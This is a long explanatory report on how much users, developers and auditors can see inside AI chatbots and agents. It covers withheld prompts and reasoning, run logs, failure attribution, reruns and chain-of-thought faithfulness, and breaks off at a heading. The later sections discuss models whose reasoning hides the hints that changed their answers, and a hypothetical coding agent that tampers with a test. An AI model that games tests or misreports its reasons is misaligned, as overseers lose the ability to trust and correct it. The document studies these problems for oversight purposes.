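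Anthropic and xAI both publish their chatbot prompts, though Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major laboratory to do so. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI's public repository covers Grok on its own website and on X. It also includes text that xAI places in front of developers' prompts, so a developer's system prompt for Grok isn't necessarily the full set of instructions. Outsiders can't confirm that the published text is what is running. In July 2025, for instance, xAI accidentally put old instructions back into use.

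### Which model answered

The model menu shows the user's selection, but one name can cover several models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, as of late October 2026, GPT-6 Sol answers at every thinking level except Pro, which uses the larger GPT-6 Astra. Free users get GPT-5.6 Luna.

ChatGPT may also switch automatically to another available model when users reach their limit for the higher thinking levels. On the most expensive personal plan, it switches from GPT-6 Pro to GPT-5.6 when the weekly allowance runs out. Business customers have a setting that lets ChatGPT use extra thinking when the user has selected Instant.

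Other switches depend on what the user writes. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI had begun testing a system that could switch models for a single message on a sensitive or emotional topic (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. The next month, OpenAI (2025) gave signs of acute distress as an example of a trigger.

Many users also disliked the automatic choice between quick and slower answers, because they couldn't see how it worked and it didn't always pick the most capable model. In March 2026 The Decoder reported that OpenAI had moved the feature into a settings menu. A few months later, Instant could again pass harder questions to GPT-5.5 Thinking, and OpenAI acknowledged that the app might not show this when the reasoning was brief.

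In early October 2026, OpenAI wrote on its help page that Instant no longer switched to a higher level for complex requests on the Plus and Pro plans, but that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety". By late October, OpenAI had removed both statements without explaining whether anything had changed.

Asking a chatbot which model it uses is not a reliable way to find out. ChatGPT doesn't display its model to people who haven't logged in. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked, it named GPT-5.6 Luna, but they couldn't verify its answer. Gemini's website did display the name of its default model.

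OpenAI runs real-time safety checks alongside GPT-5.6, and these sometimes interfere with legitimate requests, especially in biology and cybersecurity. Users can find it hard to tell from the screen whether the model declined a request or one of these checks stopped it.

### How providers withhold the reasoning

Another model may rewrite the reasoning text before it reaches the screen. Anthropic states that no setting in its API returns Claude's raw reasoning. A developer can request a summary written by a different model. For Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and many other models, the default is to return no reasoning text.

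In that case, the response contains an empty field where the summary would be, along with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The harness sends the encrypted copy back with the next call, and Anthropic's server decrypts it for the model. The reasoning can therefore still influence the agent's later steps, even though the developer can't read it. The developer still pays for every reasoning token. Asking Claude to write out its reasoning in the answer may not help either, because several recent models can refuse this under a category called "reasoning_extraction".

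OpenAI's approach is similar. Its *Reasoning models*, written when GPT-5.5 was current, explains that developers can request a summary of the reasoning but not the raw text, and that some must verify their organisation first. Encrypted reasoning can also pass from one call to the next. Developers get a count of the reasoning tokens, so they know how much of the output is hidden. In one example, reasoning makes up 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens, or 86 per cent.

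In another of OpenAI's examples, the model is asked for the capital of France. According to the summary, it considered that "it might be nice to add just a hint of that charm", meaning the charm of Paris, but its answer is "The capital of France is Paris." The model may have dropped the idea later in its reasoning, or the summary may have given it too much weight, and only the raw text could show which.

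Google's API returns only the final output unless the developer turns on summaries of the model's reasoning, according to Google's *Gemini thinking*. Google also uses "thought signatures", encrypted records of earlier reasoning that the developer's software has to send back. Google Cloud warns that some requests fail without them, even at the lowest thinking level.

In models that anyone can download, the raw reasoning is plain text between special markers, as the programmer Ronacher (2026) explains in *What Is Reasoning*. He adds that it can be long and confusing, which is probably a good reason to keep it apart from the answer. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* recommends that services running its downloadable models return the raw reasoning by default, and notes that OpenAI's own hosted models will not offer this for now.

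### Why they withhold it

Anthropic says it summarises its models' reasoning to prevent misuse. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says only that the company shows summaries of reasoning "for safety".

In 2025, Google replaced the raw reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro with summaries, emphasising readability. VentureBeat reported that the product manager Logan Kilpatrick called the change "purely cosmetic" and said that very few users of the Gemini app read the reasoning. Developers on Google's forum objected strongly, because they had used the raw text to find out where an agent went wrong and to adjust their instructions. One complained of having to guess why the model had failed. Kilpatrick acknowledged that some uses required the raw text and said that Google could explore restoring it in its tool for developers.

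Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, pointed to a commercial motive for showing summaries instead of the raw reasoning. A competitor can train a smaller, cheaper model on the reasoning of a better one, a technique called distillation, and summaries make this much harder. He also suggested, in what he called a cynical explanation, that companies didn't want people to notice how incoherent the raw text was.

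Readability is a good reason to show a summary by default, but it doesn't justify refusing the raw text to a developer who asks for it. The refusal needs another reason, such as concern about misuse or copying. It also makes agents harder to debug, though how much harder depends on whether the raw text would have explained the answer.

### Four positions

What someone can see depends largely on who runs each part of the system. The table compares what is visible to a chatbot user, a developer who builds on a commercial API, someone who uses a commercial model through an open-source harness such as Codex, and someone who runs a downloadable model with their own harness.

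| | Chatbot user | API developer | User of an open-source harness | Operator of a downloadable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Mostly withheld; Anthropic and xAI publish some | Shown, except text the provider adds | Shown, except text the provider adds | Shown |
| Tool descriptions | Mostly withheld | Shown for the developer's own tools | Shown for tools in the harness | Shown |
| Memory | Summarised | Shown, if the developer stores it | Shown, if the harness stores it | Shown |
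| Search queries | Mostly withheld | Shown, if the developer runs the search | Shown, if the harness runs the search | Shown |
| Pages returned | Only some shown, mainly those cited | Varies by provider | Shown, if the harness runs the search | Shown |
| Reasoning text | Summarised or withheld | Summarised or withheld | Summarised or withheld | Shown |
| Model that answered | Usually shown by name, but can change | Shown as the name in the request | Shown as the name in the request | Shown, down to the exact file |
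| Summarisers and safety checks | Mostly withheld | Withheld if the provider runs them | Withheld if the provider runs them | Shown |

With an open-source harness, a user can read the code that builds the prompt and record every tool call made on their own computer. They still can't inspect what happens inside the model call. In Codex, for example, OpenAI's server adds its own system message, encrypts the reasoning and can return an encrypted stand-in for the conversation history.

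The operator of a downloadable model can save everything, if the software keeps it. But if the agent uses a commercial search engine, the operator gets the results without learning how the engine produced them.

### What developers disclose about their agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Ten gave users a detailed record of the agent's actions and visible reasoning. Six showed summarised reasoning without a detailed record of tool use. For many of the products sold to businesses, public information didn't make clear whether customers could monitor individual runs.

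Almost all the agents used GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Some of the "visible" reasoning was probably also a summary, given how those providers handle reasoning.

Seven of the 30 agents, including Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, had an open-source harness or framework. The other 23 were fully closed. Staufer and colleagues also looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent, such as test results and known incidents, and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. Some developers may have done tests that they didn't publish. The team invited all the developers to correct the entries, but only four sent substantive comments.

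### What regulators and auditors get

Regulators can receive some information that the public can't. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories send a Model Report to the European Commission's AI Office. The code, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, requires the report to describe the principles the model should follow, how it should rank different instructions and which topics it should refuse, and to provide "the system prompt".

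That wording fits a product with one fixed prompt better than a chatbot that assembles its prompt for each session. A company could supply its core prompt and leave out the blocks for memory or web search. Even a complete set of templates would not include the memories stored about a user or the web pages retrieved for a particular question.

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine under another EU law, the Digital Services Act. This adds duties for OpenAI, which must undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues advise auditors to test the app rather than the API, which gives different results, and to repeat each question.

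Strauss and colleagues go further and recommend that providers expose a standard record of every search step, from the query to the pages retrieved and the sources cited. For the question about live chat software, this record would have included the 84 Reddit threads. An auditor would still have had to find out whether the threads affected the answer.

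## Tracing a result to its cause when the full log is available

Suppose the auditor of that ChatGPT answer had the system prompt, each model output, each search query and all 221 items that came back. A company that runs its own agent can store all of this, except any reasoning text that the model's provider withholds. The auditor could then read every Reddit excerpt in the model's prompt, but still wouldn't know whether the recommendation would have been different without them.

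### What a run log holds

Many developers record runs with OpenTelemetry, an open standard from ordinary software engineering for following a request through many programs. It records each operation as a span, with a name, start and end times, an identifier and a set of labelled details. For a model call, the details can include the model's name, its settings, the prompt and the output. A span also includes the identifier of the operation that started it, so software can display the record of the whole run, called a trace, as a nested outline.

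In Anthropic's sample session, the user asked Claude Code to research session timeouts with a subagent and then fix the problem. A trace of such a run might look like this:

```
run: research session timeouts, then fix them
    model call: requests a subagent
    tool call: subagent
        model call: requests two files
        tool call: read first file
        tool call: read second file
        model call: writes the report
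    model call: requests an edit
    tool call: edit file
    model call: writes the reply
```

The log contains both files, although the main agent's prompt never did. An investigator can therefore see information that the agent did not have when it made the edit, and has to open the span for the model call that produced the edit to see what the prompt contained. The outline shows only which operation started which, and does not record that a sentence in the subagent's report led to the edit.

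Logs can still show mistakes that aren't visible in the final answer. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) collected 148 traces in a version of this format from two agents, one that answers research questions and one that fixes software bugs. In one trace, the model wrote that it would call the search agent, but the code it produced only printed the task description. In another, the model printed a tool's entire output even though its instructions set a limit of 500 characters.

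Such a line is hard to find. The bug-fixing agent's traces averaged about 617,000 tokens, and the longest trace in the collection had 7.5 million. A log that stores every prompt in full repeats most of its text many times.

### What happened, what influenced it and what supports it

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing agents, separates three questions that people often confuse when they ask why an agent did something: what happened during the run, what influenced the result, and what evidence supports the result. The survey points out that a false memory can cause an action without providing any evidence for it.

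The saved note "skip the payment test, it is broken" is out of date once the server that the test needs is running again. An agent that starts a new session with the note still runs every test except that one.

| Question | Answer in this case | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The note was in the prompt, and the agent skipped the test | Read the log |
| What influenced the result? | The note, if the agent would have run the test without it | Remove the note and run the agent again |
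| What evidence supports the result? | None, because the server is working | Check the note against the server |

A source can also support an answer without having influenced it, as when a model produces the answer from its training and then cites a web page that confirms it. A reader who finds the claim on that page has checked that the answer is well supported, but has learned little about where it came from. Conversely, the Reddit threads may have influenced the answer even though it never cited them.

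The survey represents a run as a graph of texts and events connected by labelled links. It also notes each link's origin. The harness can record some links directly, such as which tool produced which output. A person or a model has to infer others afterwards, including almost every link meaning that one thing depended on another. For example, a log can show that a subagent sent a message, but not that the outcome would have been different without it. The weakest links are those the agent declares itself, such as a citation or a stated reason.

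The survey reports three gaps in the field:

- Few systems combine a detailed record of a run with several uses of it, such as debugging, checking claims and blocking unsafe actions.
- None of the benchmarks in its catalogue tests the complete chain from sources through actions to the final answer.
- Descriptions of tracing systems rarely mention any protection against someone altering the log afterwards.

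The survey started from 15 chosen works and followed citations, so it may have missed systems that fill these gaps. No independent second reader checked its ratings. The lack of protection against tampering still matters for outside audits, because the company under investigation usually holds the log.

### Finding the faulty step by reading

Most research on using logs has had the narrower aim of identifying which step was at fault in a failed run. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) created a test of this, called Who&When, in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* The test contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents work together on questions that require research. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run.

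The definition of "decisive" is causal. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Step t is decisive if

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0.

If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts. The experts applied this definition by reading the logs and judging what would have happened, without rerunning the agents. They marked 15 to 30 per cent of their first labels as uncertain and settled these by discussion.

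Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o and tested three methods of finding the mistake. The model read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. The best method for identifying the agent responsible was right 53.5 per cent of the time, and the best for identifying the step was right 14.2 per cent. On the shorter logs, reading everything at once was worse than picking a step at random. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods had close to zero accuracy.

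TRAIL set a harder task in the same year. Its annotators had marked 841 errors in the 148 traces, and a model had to find each error and name its type. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both right 18 per cent of the time on the research traces and 5 per cent on the programming traces. Three of the eight models could not process the programming traces because the logs were too long for their context windows.

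Methods have since improved a great deal. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to work out which steps used information from which earlier steps. It then looks for suspicious steps, traces their sources and effects, and picks the one that best explains the failure. In one Who&When run, a system of agents had to count the films that appeared in both of two top-ten lists. A browsing agent retrieved the correct table at step 12, but a second agent left out *Demon Slayer* when comparing the lists at step 16, and the system answered five instead of six at step 19. DeFA correctly chose step 16 as the cause of the failure.

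Deng and colleagues also ran the three 2025 methods with the same newer model, GLM-5.2. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each method found the exact step:

| Method | Natural failures (Who&When) | Planted errors (part of Who&When Pro) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 17.9 | 69.7 |
| Step by step | 27.2 | 69.0 |
| Repeated halving | 31.5 | 64.3 |
| DeFA | 52.7 | 80.3 |

The planted errors come from *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 collection of 12,326 failed runs. Its software replays a successful run exactly up to some step and then injects a single error. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the collection keeps only runs in which the error turns success into failure. The labels therefore have a much firmer causal basis than labels that rely on a reader's judgement. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left out the single-agent runs because scores on them were close to the maximum.

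But planted errors seem much easier to find than natural ones. The same model, using the same simple method of reading the whole log at once, scores 18 per cent on natural failures and 70 per cent on planted errors. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap for a small program that learns from labelled failures which words and letter sequences mark a faulty step. The program found the exact step for 91 per cent of the planted errors, but for only 27 and 37 per cent of the failures in two collections of natural failures.

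This is partly because the runs differ in length. Runs with planted errors average about six recorded steps, while those in one of the natural collections average 27. But the program also missed most of the errors in the other natural collection, where runs average only nine steps.

When Duan and colleagues hid the content words and the task description, the program still found 87 per cent of the planted errors. This suggests that it can find a mistake without information about what went wrong, and it may be detecting traces of how the errors were planted. On agent software that it had not seen in training, it found 49 per cent of the errors, about the same as always choosing the last step.

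The figures for natural failures are the relevant ones for a developer with a failed run, and the best of them is only a little over half. Faulty labels may account for some of the remaining misses. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had three people label each of 486 failed runs, and at least two of them agreed on 98 per cent of the customer-service runs and 92 per cent of the longer programming runs. Its critical errors often came in the middle or later part of a run, whereas those in the studies by Zhao, Shen and their colleagues mostly came early. The collections differ in their tasks and in how they define a critical error, so there may be no general rule about where to look first.

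### Changing one thing and running again

A reader of logs can mistake something that accompanies failure for its cause. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) gives an example from a collection of simulated attacks on agents. Of the attacks that succeeded, 84.9 per cent reached the agent through the response of an outside service, but 84.6 per cent of the test tasks delivered the attack that way. The high share therefore reflects how the researchers built the collection, and gives no clear sign that agents are more easily fooled by this route.

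Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames an agent's behaviour on something in its history should test the claim by experiment. The test has four parts:

1. Stop the run at the chosen step and save the state of the computer, including files and running programs.
2. Change one item in the history that the agent will receive.
3. Let the same agent continue from the saved state, many times.
4. Do the same with the history unchanged, and compare the results.

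For the payment test, the item is the saved note, and the quantity to measure is

effect = P(agent skips the test, with the note) − P(agent skips the test, without the note).

If the agent skips the test in 90 per cent of runs with the note and 10 per cent without it, the note raises the skip rate by 80 percentage points. If the rate is the same either way, the note had no effect on that decision, even if it seems to explain the decision well.

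Besides removing an item, an investigator can correct a mistake in the history, add a new one, or replace a passage with harmless text of the same length. Such a replacement helps separate the effect of what the passage says from the effect of a longer prompt. The investigator can also keep every word of a passage and change only the label that identifies its author to the model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment that did this with false claims in mathematical and logical arguments. The rate at which models openly corrected a claim differed by 23 to 93 percentage points depending on whether it appeared as the model's own thought or as someone else's message.

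The experiment needs care when the mistake changed something outside the prompt. Suppose an agent deleted a file at step 5. If the investigator removes step 5 from the history but doesn't restore the file, the agent continues in a situation that no real run would have produced. The result shows how the record of the deletion affects the agent, but not what would have happened if the file had still been there. To find that out, the investigator has to restore the file as well, or restart the run from before step 5.

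Even a careful copy of the computer can be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, and continued each one with a fixed script instead of a language model. When tools had a 5 per cent chance of failing, 9 of the 24 restored copies behaved differently from the original run, and this rose to 20 when the chance was 20 per cent.

The saved files were identical to the originals, but they did not include the computer's position in its sequence of random numbers. Five copies of the same state always agreed with one another, so comparing copies would not have revealed the problem. Once the team saved the position too, every copy matched the original run. The final result was the same throughout because the script kept retrying failed tools. The experiment does not show how much missing information like this would affect a real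 agent.

Few researchers restore a run partway through and let the same agent continue. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model counted one paper that used this method, and the other counted three.

### Why one rerun proves little

Suppose an agent fails a task, then succeeds after a developer removes a suspicious note and runs the agent again. If the agent solves the task half the time anyway, there was a 50 per cent chance that the second run would succeed even if the note made no difference.

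Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the problem, as the two Django runs showed. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab sent a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and the other 8 gave it as "New York City".

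The variation comes from arithmetic. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. For example,

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1,

because 0.1 is too small to register when the computer adds it to 10²⁰. Servers process requests from many users together in batches, and for speed they arrange the additions differently depending on the size of the batch. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different token scores at a busy time and a quiet one. A run log can contain every word that went into and out of the model and still lack this cause, because it depends on what other people were asking at the time.

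Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. The fix made the model slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved version.

Others have since made deterministic inference faster. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 per cent, compared with 61.5 per cent for the improved version from Thinking Machines Lab. SGLang also lets users fix the random draws, so they can exactly repeat runs at higher temperatures.

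People who run a model themselves can use these fixes, but users of a commercial service depend on the provider. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to a hosted model twice, with the same setting for the random draws, and none of the four pairs of answers matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls produced matching answers.

Exact repetition is useful for debugging, but a single comparison can't show that the content of the note caused the failure. If a developer removes the note and the repeated run succeeds, the edit made the difference, but a harmless change of wording might also have changed a close choice between two tokens. To see whether the content matters in general, the developer still has to try many random draws or many harmless edits.

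The number of runs this takes depends on the size of the effect. Suppose the agent succeeds with probability p in one condition and q in the other, and let m be the average of the two. By a standard formula, the number of runs needed in each condition is

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² / (p − q)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For success rates of 70 and 50 per cent,

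n = [1.96 × 0.693 + 0.84 × 0.678]² / 0.04 ≈ 93.

| Success rates to tell apart | Runs per condition |
|---|---|
| 70% and 20% | 15 |
| 70% and 50% | 93 |
| 70% and 60% | 356 |
| 70% and 65% | 1,377 |

A large effect therefore takes fairly few runs to confirm, while a small one takes more than most budgets allow. Testing every step of a 40-step run, one change at a time, takes 40 × 93 = 3,720 altered runs. Because the chance of success changes as a run goes on, each step also needs its own 93 unaltered continuations as controls, which doubles the total to 7,440.

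Forty tests, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, would also flag two steps on average even if none mattered. Keeping the chance of any false alarm across all forty near 5 per cent takes a stricter threshold, which raises the number of runs needed to about 197 per condition, or 7,880 altered runs.

Changing one step at a time can also miss a cause. If the false claim about the payment test is in both the saved notes and the project file, the agent may still skip the test when only one of them is removed, so neither would seem to be a cause. Changing two steps at a time could reveal this, but testing all 780 pairs would take more than 72,000 altered runs.

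A practical investigation therefore starts with reading the log, then uses reruns to test the few steps that seem most likely to be the cause. In one of the natural collections that Duan and colleagues used, their program's top three choices included the labelled step in 78 per cent of failures. Testing only those three steps takes 279 altered runs instead of 3,720, but would miss the labelled step in the other 22 per cent.

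Comparing many runs can also reveal a pattern that no single log shows. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite *ChainSWE* (2026), which tested coding agents on fixing several bugs in the same project. The agents fixed 58.9 per cent of the bugs when the researchers reset the project to a correct state before each one, but only 36.5 per cent when they had to work with the code left by earlier fixes. Someone reading the log of one failed run could see the inherited code, but could not tell whether the agent would have fixed the bug without it.

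### The case that agents are easier to check

A well-designed agent has boundaries between its parts, where people can see what passes through and decide what to allow. For this reason, *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love* (Alglave, 2026) suggests that agents may be "a blessing in disguise", even though they can seem harder to understand than a model that answers in one call.

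Alglave gives the example of her grandmother, who needs to renew a passport with the help of an AI system. The developer can limit which personal documents the system may open, record the source of each fact, and check the form against the official rules before anything is sent. If the system fails, a person at the passport office can take over. None of this requires anyone to know how the model works inside. Alglave also suggests that a carefully built agent might get good enough results from a small, specialised model, which could be easier to test than the largest ones.

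Suppose a user asks for the train fare to Lyon and the answer is €25. A single model call would leave no source to check this against, but an agent's log shows which search returned the fare and when. Ordinary code can compare the fare in the reply with the search results and block the reply if they don't match. An investigator can also substitute different search results and see whether the answer changes.

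Alglave's article is an opinion column with no measurements, and her claim applies only to well-designed systems. She acknowledges that agents are hard to keep within fixed limits today because models can fail to follow their instructions. The boundaries also help only people who can see them, and the developers of most of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues reviewed did not give users a detailed record of each run.

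Still, she is right about many questions. It is easier to check what an agent did, and whether its sources support its answer, than to check an answer from a single call. The advantage is smaller for questions about causes, because each step adds another possible influence, so finding the cause takes more reruns.

Suppose the agent recommended the €25 ticket although a €19 one was available. If the cheaper ticket is missing from the search results, the fault lies in the search. Otherwise it lies in the last model call, which had both prices in its prompt and produced the higher one. In that case, a reader can use the log to trace the error to one call in a long run, but can't tell from it why the model didn't choose the cheaper ticket. The only other text that might explain the choice is whatever the model wrote before answering.

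## Whether the model's written reasoning explains its answer

Suppose the developer investigating the €25 ticket runs a downloadable model and has all of its reasoning text, also called its chain of thought. Just before the recommendation, the model wrote that the €19 train leaves at 5.40, which is too early for most people. This may well be why it chose the more expensive ticket. But it might instead have chosen that ticket because it came first in the search results, and might have done so whatever time the €19 train left.

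Reasoning text is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact definition, in which a step in the text is faithful if the model's internal computation represents what the step describes and this representation helps cause the output. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also requires the text to disclose every relevant cause. By that standard, the line about early trains could be true and still be unfaithful if the order of the results also affected the answer.

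Monitorability is a weaker property. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026), following earlier work, defines it as "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions". The monitor can be a person or another model.

Reasoning text can be unfaithful and still useful to a monitor. Suppose a coding agent can't get a test to pass, and writes that it will change the test to expect the wrong value because the user is in a hurry. That may not be the real reason, since the agent might have done the same for a patient user. But anyone who reads the text before the agent acts can see that it plans to tamper with the test, and can stop it.

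### The hint experiment

No one has a record of a model's true reasons to compare with its reasoning text. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) therefore describes all existing measures of faithfulness as proxies. The most common test gets around the problem by planting a cause:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
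2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours C.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer switches to the hinted one.
4. Count how often the reasoning text in those cases mentions the hint.

If a model switches 200 answers and mentions the hint in its reasoning for 50 of them, the acknowledgement rate is 25 per cent. In the other 150 cases, its reasoning gives some other justification for an answer that the hint apparently caused.

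Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, which Barez and colleagues describe, every worked example in the prompt had its correct answer in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent on a set of tasks. The models' reasoning never mentioned the pattern, and when B was wrong, they wrote detailed arguments for it.

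This particular trick hardly works any more. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested it with medical questions on newer versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. The models picked B in only 1 or 2 per cent of the cases where B was wrong. None of their explanations mentioned the position of the answers, but the position had little influence on which answer they picked.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that more direct hints still changed models' answers. They tested six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. In an example that Barez and colleagues retell, the prompt for a trigonometry problem included the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation of several steps, some with invented arithmetic, that arrived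 at 4.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment on 12 downloadable models. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. Some hints appealed to an authority or to the model's earlier answer. Others were presented as coming from the file's metadata, the grading software or a stolen answer key. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

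How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They acknowledged only 35.5 per cent of the hints about their own earlier answers. Young also cites a test of DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles, in which the model reported 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

### What the reasoning contains and the answer leaves out

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, used the same 12 models to measure how much readers would miss if they saw only the answer. In 10,506 of roughly 35,000 runs with a hint, the model gave the hinted wrong answer. A program then searched the reasoning and the answer separately for telltale words, such as "professor" or "metadata".

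| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning mentions the hint** | 3,402 (32.4%) | 5,820 (55.4%) |
| **Reasoning doesn't mention it** | 48 (0.5%) | 1,236 (11.8%) |

In 55.4 per cent of the 10,506 cases, the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in 11.8 per cent it appeared in neither. Someone who read only the answers would therefore have found no sign of the hint in about two-thirds of the cases. Of the 9,222 cases in which the hint appeared in the reasoning, it was missing from the answer in 63.1 per cent.

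One question was about the share of Americans who consider a free press very important, and it came with a hint supposedly obtained through unauthorised access to the answer key. Both DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b referred to the answer key in their reasoning and chose the hinted option. DeepSeek-R1 also named the source in its answer, while gpt-oss-120b replied with just the letter B.

One-letter answers like this account for most of the omissions in the models that left out the hint most often. gpt-oss-120b never mentioned a hint in its answer in any of its 819 cases. A one-letter answer leaves out all reasoning, honest or not, so the 55.4 per cent figure doesn't measure concealment. A few cases are more troubling. In one, on a question about diabetes and urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning supported option B, but the hint pointed to D. The model answered D and justified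 it with a medical mechanism that appeared nowhere in its reasoning.

The word search also misses paraphrases, and it counts a mention even if the model brings up the professor only to disagree. The paper defines a case by the final answer, so the total may include some mistakes the model would have made without a hint.

### How much depends on the measure

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows how much the choice of method can change the results. Young took 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer and used three systems to decide whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The first searched for set phrases. The second did the same, then passed the cases without a match to a panel of three language models. The third used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

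| Acknowledgement rate (%) | Set phrases | Phrases plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 models | 74.4 | 82.6 | 69.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5 | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5 | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5 | 37.1 | 39.7 |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models under the panel and seventh under Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. The methods differ most on hints that appeal to an authority, where the panel's figure is 97.3 per cent and Claude's is 53.9. Nearly all the models' reasoning named the professor, but Claude often judged that the text did not present the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer.

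The 39 per cent that Chen and colleagues reported for DeepSeek-R1 came from yet another method, with different prompts and a different version of the model. Comparing models is therefore of little use unless the same method produced both figures, and even then another method may rank the models differently. Seed-1.6-Flash, however, has the lowest rate under all three methods.

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test mistakes incomplete reasoning for unfaithful reasoning. A model performs a huge number of operations simultaneously, so any account of them in a few paragraphs has to leave things out. For some models, more than half of the texts that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. The models also mentioned hints much more often when they were allowed to generate more text.

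This is a fair objection to calling every omission a false account, but it is less helpful to someone who needs to know about the particular influence the text left out. If a hiring agent's reasoning describes an applicant's skills accurately but omits the effect of the applicant's name, an investigator would want to find that omission.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, have a different complaint. Tests that rely on tricking a model tell us less and less as models stop falling for the tricks. They propose asking whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. In one of their tasks, a model judges from a short description whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then predicts how the first will judge a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If A₀ is the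 accuracy of the predictions without the explanation and A₁ the accuracy with it, the score is

(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If it raises accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent, the score is 0.05 / 0.20, or 25 per cent.

Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the scores ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. The results were similar when the predictor read the reasoning text instead of the explanation written for the user. The explanations were informative, but they left most of the wrong predictions uncorrected. Between 5 and 15 per cent of them misled all five models that made the predictions. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were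 swapped, it chose to swerve.

### When the model needs to reason in writing

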